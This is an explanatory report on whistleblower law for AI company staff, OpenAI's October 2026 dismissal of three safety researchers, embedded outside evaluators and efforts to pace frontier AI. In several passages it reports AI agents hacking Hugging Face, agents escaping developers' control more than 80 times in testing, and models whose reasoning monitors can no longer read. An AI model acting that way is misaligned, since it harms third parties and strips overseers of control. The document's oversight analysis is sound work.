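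In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the company's earlier agreements and review its efforts to change them. *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, covers their letter. An SEC rule prohibits stopping people from reporting possible breaches of securities law to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The complaint mentioned the risks of AI, but its legal basis was the wording of the contracts, which illustrates how hard it was to find a law that creating those risks might break.

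Senators took up the issue that summer. Senator Schatz's office pointed out in a letter that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether the company followed these practices itself. Senator Charles Grassley cited both the hurried tests and the agreements in his own letter.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew the terms, 13 current and former staff of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", six of them anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that they wanted to be able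 to raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation. They asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles.

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. It will set up a "verifiably" anonymous process, in The Verge's summary of the letter, through which current and former employees can take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
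3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns about its technology with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding, since it would sometimes permit an employee to reveal secrets to the public. The signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, but they did not say who would judge whether a process is adequate or has failed. If an employee thinks the board ignored a warning, and the board thinks it considered the warning and rejected it, they would probably disagree about whether the process failed.

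These were requests for voluntary promises. Legislators have since put parts of the first two principles into law, and much less of the last two.

### The law in late 2026

The table summarises the main rules for staff of AI companies.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the AI safety law that SB 53 created | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | Court orders and legal fees |
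| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act, including reasonable suspicions | The company, a public authority or, under certain conditions, the public | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| New York Labor Law, section 740, in force | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A superior or a public body | Reinstatement, back pay and penalties |
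| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025 | Employees and contractors | A security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or a superior | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly closes the gap for lawful dangers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A covered employee can report a danger even if the company has broken no rule, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a serious danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model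 that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 also makes some unsafe behaviour illegal, which gives staff more to report. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the group thought OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were for models that could act autonomously for long periods, and that this model could not. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. An employee who agreed with the watchdog could have reported the release to the attorney general with only a reasonable belief that the company had broken the law.

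Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send anyone who uses it monthly updates, and pass reports on to officers and directors every quarter. These requirements resemble the second Right to Warn principle, except that they don't include reporting to an outside organisation.

SB 53's biggest limit is that it covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents. A researcher who trains base models, as Jacob Coxon did, probably does not qualify and would have to rely on section 1102.5 instead. The list of people to whom a covered employee can report does not include journalists or nonprofit groups.

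Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure their models and report serious incidents, so failing to deal with a serious danger may itself be a breach. Staff can report directly to a public authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has run a secure reporting tool since November 2025. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to get the breach dealt with.

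The directive also overrides secrecy agreements where an employee had reasonable grounds to think that disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. An employer that dismisses someone who made a protected report has to show that it had other grounds. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so the details vary. It doesn't apply to DeepMind's main staff in London. Since 1998, British law has protected workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not the danger breaks a law. They need stronger grounds to report it to anyone other than their employer or a regulator.

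New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting duties for frontier developers from January 2027, has no whistleblower protection of its own, though an earlier draft did. Staff in New York can use the state's general whistleblower law, which since 2022 has covered dangers to public health or safety even when they break no law. It does not have SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. Employees must normally try to tell their employer before going to a public body, unless the danger is imminent and serious or they have good reason to fear harm or a cover-up.

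Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the Senate with supporters from both parties, but it is still a proposal. It would let staff report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It is broader than SB 53 because it would cover staff in every job and would not require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Employees would complain to the Department of Labor and could later go to federal court. Employers could not make them sign away these rights or force disputes into private arbitration.

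### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dispute began with an article about Astra on 1 September, which claimed that a new technique made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened an internal leak investigation. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

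Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. Some of the researchers had set their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

The researchers deny leaking and say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside. Each has described being given a different reason.

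Korbak was told that he had dealt with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing and did not specify what he had done wrong. He believes the company dismissed him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

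Balesni was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property. He had been working on an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. He says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak and two colleagues add in their letter that Balesni coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, and kept his managers informed.

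Wang was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the executive had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it after she asked nearly a year earlier. The executive's messages appeared alongside her own in her inbox. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI describes the dismissals differently. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement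 in full. The company told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* carries NPR's report.

A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. That could mean it objected to something Wang did with that access, but it has not said what.

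Both sides agree that the three worked on safety, that two of them helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI dismissed them during a search for a leaker. They also agree that Korbak and Balesni had talked to Greenblatt. Korbak defends disappearing messages as a standard security precaution. The two sides don't disagree in public about policy either, since OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include admitting outside auditors and keeping models' reasoning readable.

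OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether the rules were clear. The researchers say that OpenAI was still writing its policy on outside investigators during the METR inquiry, so conduct that was normal in September became a reason for dismissal in October. OpenAI says its policies are clear but has not published the relevant ones or described a specific violation.

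There are reasons to doubt both explanations of motive. OpenAI had tolerated open criticism from these employees. thezvi recounts that Korbak once wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. Even Balesni later said that part of him hoped for an innocent explanation, such as a badly run investigation made worse by paranoia and lack of sleep (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

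But dismissing three prominent safety researchers at once, without written reasons, is an odd way to handle three separate breaches of policy. OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says he had taken security concerns to the board. According to thezvi, OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, which made the company look worse and may be why it was vaguer in 2026. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

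### Whether the law would have covered the three

The answer depends on which of their conversations led to the dismissals.

Under SB 53, all three were probably covered employees, because they tested models for misbehaviour, wrote safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) or investigated an incident. Their warnings to managers could count as protected disclosures if they had reasonable cause to believe that less readable models created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that a general worry about future designs is not specific. Even the Hugging Face attack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, though it might be evidence of a risk that large.

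SB 53 would not protect conversations with METR or Greenblatt, since neither is a public authority or a superior. If Korbak's messages to METR were the real reason for his dismissal, the law would not help him even if every message was about a catastrophic risk.

The burden of proof could help the researchers if they had made a protected disclosure. They would first have to show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A court could consider how the company treated other staff who used disappearing messages or opened the wrong email, and OpenAI's explanation would look weak if those staff kept their jobs.

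Anyone who told managers about a possible violation of law could also bring a claim under Section 1102.5. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, so an employee could reasonably suspect a violation. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knows about the violation. Here too, the researchers would have to link the dismissals to such a report.

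The EU directive would probably not apply to people employed in California by an American company. Even in Europe, it would not cover a private conversation with an outside expert, which is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public. New York's law has the same limit and would cover only people employed in that state. The federal bill would protect California employees' internal warnings more clearly than SB 53 does, because a warning about a failure to respond to a substantial danger would qualify. It would not protect their conversations with a nonprofit either.

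Each of these laws would help the three most if OpenAI dismissed them for complaining to their managers, and least if it dismissed them for how they dealt with outside assessors. Korbak and Balesni say they were given roughly the second reason. Yet American regulators have few people who can interpret an AI company's training records, and both companies and governments now rely on outside assessors to do it.

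### The inquiries that followed

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what information the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the representatives wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, and a promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. As members of the minority party, they could not compel OpenAI to reply.

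Their letter, citing the New York Times, also says that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees raised their concern internally without success. SB 53 would have let them take it to the attorney general if they thought it involved a catastrophic danger or a breach of the company's published framework.

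California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. The suit relies on unfair business practice and nuisance laws, not the rules against retaliation. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack.

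The lawsuit could still matter to whistleblowers. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If even a prosecutor with subpoenas has trouble getting the facts, an employee who knows which records to ask for could be very valuable. Bonta blames the attack on an internal culture that puts growth above safety (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)), and staff would be the obvious witnesses to that culture.

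### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. Competitors or foreign governments could use a stolen design to build the same system without its safeguards. Weeks before the dismissals became public, police arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. To sue over a stolen trade secret, a company also has to show that it took reasonable steps to protect the secret, which is harder if staff discuss sensitive work on personal phones. Disappearing messages protect a conversation if someone steals the phone, but they also stop the employer from checking what an employee shared.

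Leaks can also harm safety. The three researchers wrote that the article about Astra had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the article confused, but he too worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a company learns that a rival has gained an advantage from a less readable design, it has a reason to copy that design.

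Trust is the third reason. Researchers may stop writing down doubts or sharing early results if they think a colleague will pass them to outsiders. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they "cannot do the work in front of us without a high degree of trust".

These arguments justify keeping model designs, trained parameters and security details from the public, but not forbidding criticism that contains none of these, as OpenAI's old exit agreements did. They also give little reason to forbid a confidential report to a regulator, or to an assessor who has promised secrecy. OpenAI could have given the three a written explanation without revealing anything new to them, although the three could have used it as evidence in court.

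Clear rules would protect companies and staff better than trust alone. Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR's embedded staff except in listed categories with a high risk of leaking, such as model architectures, so employees know in advance what they may share. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI for similar rules, and thezvi thinks the clarity of those rules will be an early test of whether the company wants its staff to talk to auditors. Such rules would still not help an employee whose concern is a secret architecture, the subject that worried Balesni most.

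### Embedded assessors as a channel for staff

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, whose researchers will work inside the company or have access to its systems. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine human control, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

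Altman had promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* makes clear that its terms are not comparable to that. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but thinks they fall short of the promise. A harsher verdict comes from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), which objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessors and chooses which staff they can talk to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

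Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. For an employee with a concern, the team's rules on conversations matter more than its access to models. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with someone who is not on the list of approved contacts, such as an engineer who wants to report that a monitor has been failing, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

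The engineer therefore loses confidentiality at the first step, which is a serious deterrent after October. Wang has said she worries staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on. But the tip might still show Apollo where to look, and OpenAI could not hide a refusal to confirm it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to talk to people not on the approved list.

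Transluce's six-week assessment is due to start in early December. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. It will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Directors could then learn of a problem that managers had played down, though the public might not, and the committee would have to decide whether to act. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had addressed their letter to the same committee a month earlier.

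## How employees' views reach governments, and whether they change policy

Outside assessors and company directors cannot pass laws, so employees who want a regulation or a treaty have to persuade people in government, whom they can reach in several ways.

### Routes from company staff to governments

An open letter is the easiest channel to organise, and politicians can quote it to support something they already want. Gottheimer endorsed Pacing the Frontier a week after it appeared. The Next Web reported that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, linked the letter to his bill to make AI developers keep a way to shut their systems down. But Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July, five days before employees published the letter, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

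At a hearing, legislators can question an expert and notice an evasive answer. But current employees mostly testify on behalf of their company, as all four did in New York in October 2026. The people who can speak for themselves have therefore usually left the company, and they know less each month about what it is doing.

Advice to officials attracts less attention. Belfield counted more than 30 national and international AI strategies that the AI community had contributed to by 2020. The European Commission also appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society to advise it, and Commissioner Margrethe Vestager strongly indicated that EU regulation would build on their work. Scripps News' *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* describes current and former employees taking their warnings to Capitol Hill in September 2026. Many members of Congress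 still did not fully understand the technology, which made it hard to build support for any particular bill. Haas expected officials to turn to experts when they were uncertain, but here uncertainty also gave them a reason to wait, and the briefings Congress was planning were with company leaders.

A new group in the House of Representatives may give AI company employees another way to reach lawmakers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen members from both parties. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to ask its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services what went wrong.

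Some employees move into government, which Haas would call institutionalisation. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist of its British counterpart. People also move the other way, as Korbak and Wang did when they left the British institute for OpenAI.

Letters and hearings leave a public record and private advice mostly doesn't, so outsiders will tend to give letters too much credit.

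### How to test for influence

A government can adopt a policy that experts recommended without having been influenced by them. Four questions help to establish whether the experts had any influence.

- Would it have happened anyway? Other groups may have wanted the same measure, or officials may already have been preparing it.
- Does the timing fit? A letter cannot cause a decision that came before it.
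- Do officials cite the experts? This is useful evidence but weak on its own, because politicians like to quote experts who agree with them.
- Does the measure match what the experts asked for? A match on an unusual detail or phrase counts for more than a match on a general aim such as "safety".

The first question matters most and is the hardest to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill has a 30 per cent chance of passing without a staff letter and a 40 per cent chance with one. If the bill passes, and assuming the letter never costs it any votes, the chance that the letter made the difference is (40 − 30) ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. If the bill fails, the letter still improved its chances. Nobody can observe the 30 per cent, so researchers have to estimate it from who else was pushing for the bill and what officials were already doing.

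### The campaign against autonomous weapons

AI researchers' longest campaign has been against weapons that select and kill targets by themselves. In early 2013, a coalition of nonprofit groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Later that year, the member countries of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start discussing these weapons. Belfield reports that researchers talked privately with diplomats, helped with viral videos and organised mass open letters. The best-known letter came out in July 2015, and another followed when the countries replaced their informal meetings with a formal group of government experts. Belfield credits researchers with key roles in getting arms control groups to take up the issue and in starting the UN talks.

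The timing supports only part of this. Governments agreed to hold talks almost two years before the 2015 letter, so the letter cannot have prompted them. Researchers who had joined the campaign earlier may have helped, and Belfield traces the campaign's roots to at least 2004. But human rights groups were also pressing for a ban, and in spring 2013 a UN investigator, Christof Heyns, urged countries to stop developing autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. The talks would probably have started without the computer scientists, though perhaps later and with less press coverage.

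The signers of the 2015 letter wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. By the end of 2025, twelve years after the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided to discuss the subject, they still had not agreed on a treaty. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, none of them binding. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. The convention's members gave their expert group until a review conference in November 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement. They work by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, and both Russia and the United States have opposed new binding rules.

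In 2020 Belfield thought the prospects of the campaign against autonomous weapons resembled those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions at the same stage. The comparison has become much less convincing. Landmine campaigners got a treaty in 1997, five years after founding their coalition, because friendly governments left the consensus talks and negotiated among themselves. Campaigners could also count the people mines had maimed, whereas Belfield found no such data for autonomous weapons.

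The 2018 boycott of the Korean university KAIST was more successful. The university soon said that it would not work on autonomous weapons, which was almost exactly what the boycott demanded, and the timing is consistent with the boycott having prompted the statement. But Belfield describes KAIST as having "clarified" its position. If it had never planned to build such weapons, the boycott changed only its public statements. KAIST was also responding to a threat, since a research university needs foreign collaborators and a boycott by 50 researchers could disrupt its work. The case is therefore better evidence of bargaining power than of expert persuasion, and nobody has comparable power over the Russian or American armed forces.

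Many of these campaigners worked at universities, so the case shows more about the influence of AI researchers in general than about the influence of company employees.

### SB 1047 and what survived the veto

Employees openly opposed their company's position on SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents. The state could have sued them over severe harm. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should handle this kind of regulation. Anthropic supported it with some reservations.

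That August, Daniel Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI researcher, William Saunders, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. According to The Decoder, they called the company's opposition to the bill a betrayal of its original plan to study the long-term risks of advanced AI so that lawmakers could build on the results. They wrote that they had resigned because they "lost trust" that OpenAI would develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly. In September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI also urged Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it on 29 September.

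The employees therefore did not get the decision they wanted, although they may have made it closer. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The two former researchers had mainly given evidence on whether OpenAI deserved trust, which insiders know about but which did not answer Newsom's objections.

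Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. They reported in June 2025, and that September he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator.

| Provision in SB 1047 | What happened to it in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Safety plan for the largest models | Kept: large developers must publish a plan and follow it |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept, mainly for staff who manage catastrophic risks |
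| Ability to shut a model down | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Dropped |
| Duty of reasonable care, with lawsuits over severe harm | Dropped: the state can fine developers only for breaking SB 53's own rules |

About half of what the employees had supported became law within a year. It is doubtful that they caused much of this. Wiener and the nonprofit groups behind SB 1047 would almost certainly have tried again without the letters, and the academics recommended greater transparency on their own authority. The table is also consistent with legislators keeping the parts that companies would accept and dropping the expensive ones. Staff probably contributed most to the whistleblower provisions, because OpenAI's exit agreements had just shown why people needed them.

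The other ideas came back in 2026. Lieu's bill requires a means of shutdown, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, provides for independent assessment. Vetoed ideas can return in later bills, so it is hard to say when to stop tracking whether they become policy.

### What company leaders have said since July 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter Pacing the Frontier, but neither was giving in to its staff, because both companies already wanted what the signers were asking the government for. On 4 June 2026, almost eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had become the first frontier company to call for a coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. OpenAI followed within days. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes its proposal for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development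 when needed". Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials.

In June and July, companies and staff asked for the means to slow down later. In September, company leaders went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. He said companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators should confirm that they had, but he did not call for a halt to training. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones.

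Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe had they been more capable. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
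2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI.

Amodei's essay appeared four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and one day after Joe Benton published his reasons for leaving Anthropic's safety team. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) noted the timing. The Irish Times reported that staff also asked executives for a pause that week. But Altman wrote in a post, reproduced in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so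 those discussions must have started before Coxon left. Amodei's essay also runs to 3,800 words and includes a commitment that Anthropic would have needed to plan. Staff pressure probably affected the essay's date more than its content. Amodei does not mention either resignation as a reason, though chief executives seldom say in public that their employees pushed them. His title does use the employees' phrase, and the essay links to their statement.

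### The proposals to limit or measure progress

In late November both companies described how pacing might work. OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, on 30 November. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that they want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that these limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. At first this would mostly mean showing that people could still monitor the models.

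OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers note the probability *p* that the model gave to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower numbers mean better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure on 22 November and published the company's own figures, though they help its competitors. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he hoped that this would lead to "a shared scientific basis for future pacing efforts". (Zvi Mowshowitz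 is the blogger thezvi.)

Anthropic's chief science officer replied within two weeks, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss describes a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay below the limit and still make its models much more capable by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

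Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed Pacing the Frontier, which called for "technical and governance tools". Their exchange is the first public attempt by rival companies to agree on a technical tool. It also shows that some signers can set company policy themselves, so "staff pressure" is a poor description of their role.

The companies disagree about who should enforce a limit. OpenAI proposes an agreement between developers but does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei wants a law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for it: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its successors without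 people), and pacing. Under such a law, Diario TI reports, public agencies or licensed outsiders could block a model's training or release, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one.

### What changed in practice and in law

Companies have changed some of their practices. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and, on narrower terms, with OpenAI. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for part of September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic says it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

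Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* casts doubt on the Anthropic delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a step towards pacing. It also released new products as usual that autumn. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. No law requires either company to do any of this, so either can stop.

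The US government had begun to act before the employees wrote to it. In June President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models, which they finished by 1 August, according to Semafor. The government had also used export controls to have two of Anthropic's models suspended for several weeks, Fortune reported the day after the letter. The suspension was the most forceful restraint on frontier AI that year.

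The main political response afterwards was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed that each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all of it. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

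The accord overlaps with Amodei's first step, but it doesn't address the speed of development, which was the issue the employees raised. They had also asked for an international effort. The closest thing is a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei mentions in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could help governments respond to an accident, but it would not slow development.

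In Congress, party leaders responded to the same warnings in opposite ways. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said that companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", in remarks quoted in NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted immediate action in line with what "some of the leading AI voices" were asking for. His statement came two days after Amodei's essay, so he may have had chief executives in mind as much as their staff. Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax".

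The FRONTIER Act is the bill to watch. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) is dated 23 July, before the letter, so the letter could not have influenced the bill's original text. The bill grew out of a broader proposal from earlier in the year and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new commerce official would license independent assessors, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee in September.

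By November one of its two main authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Her version would also leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes.

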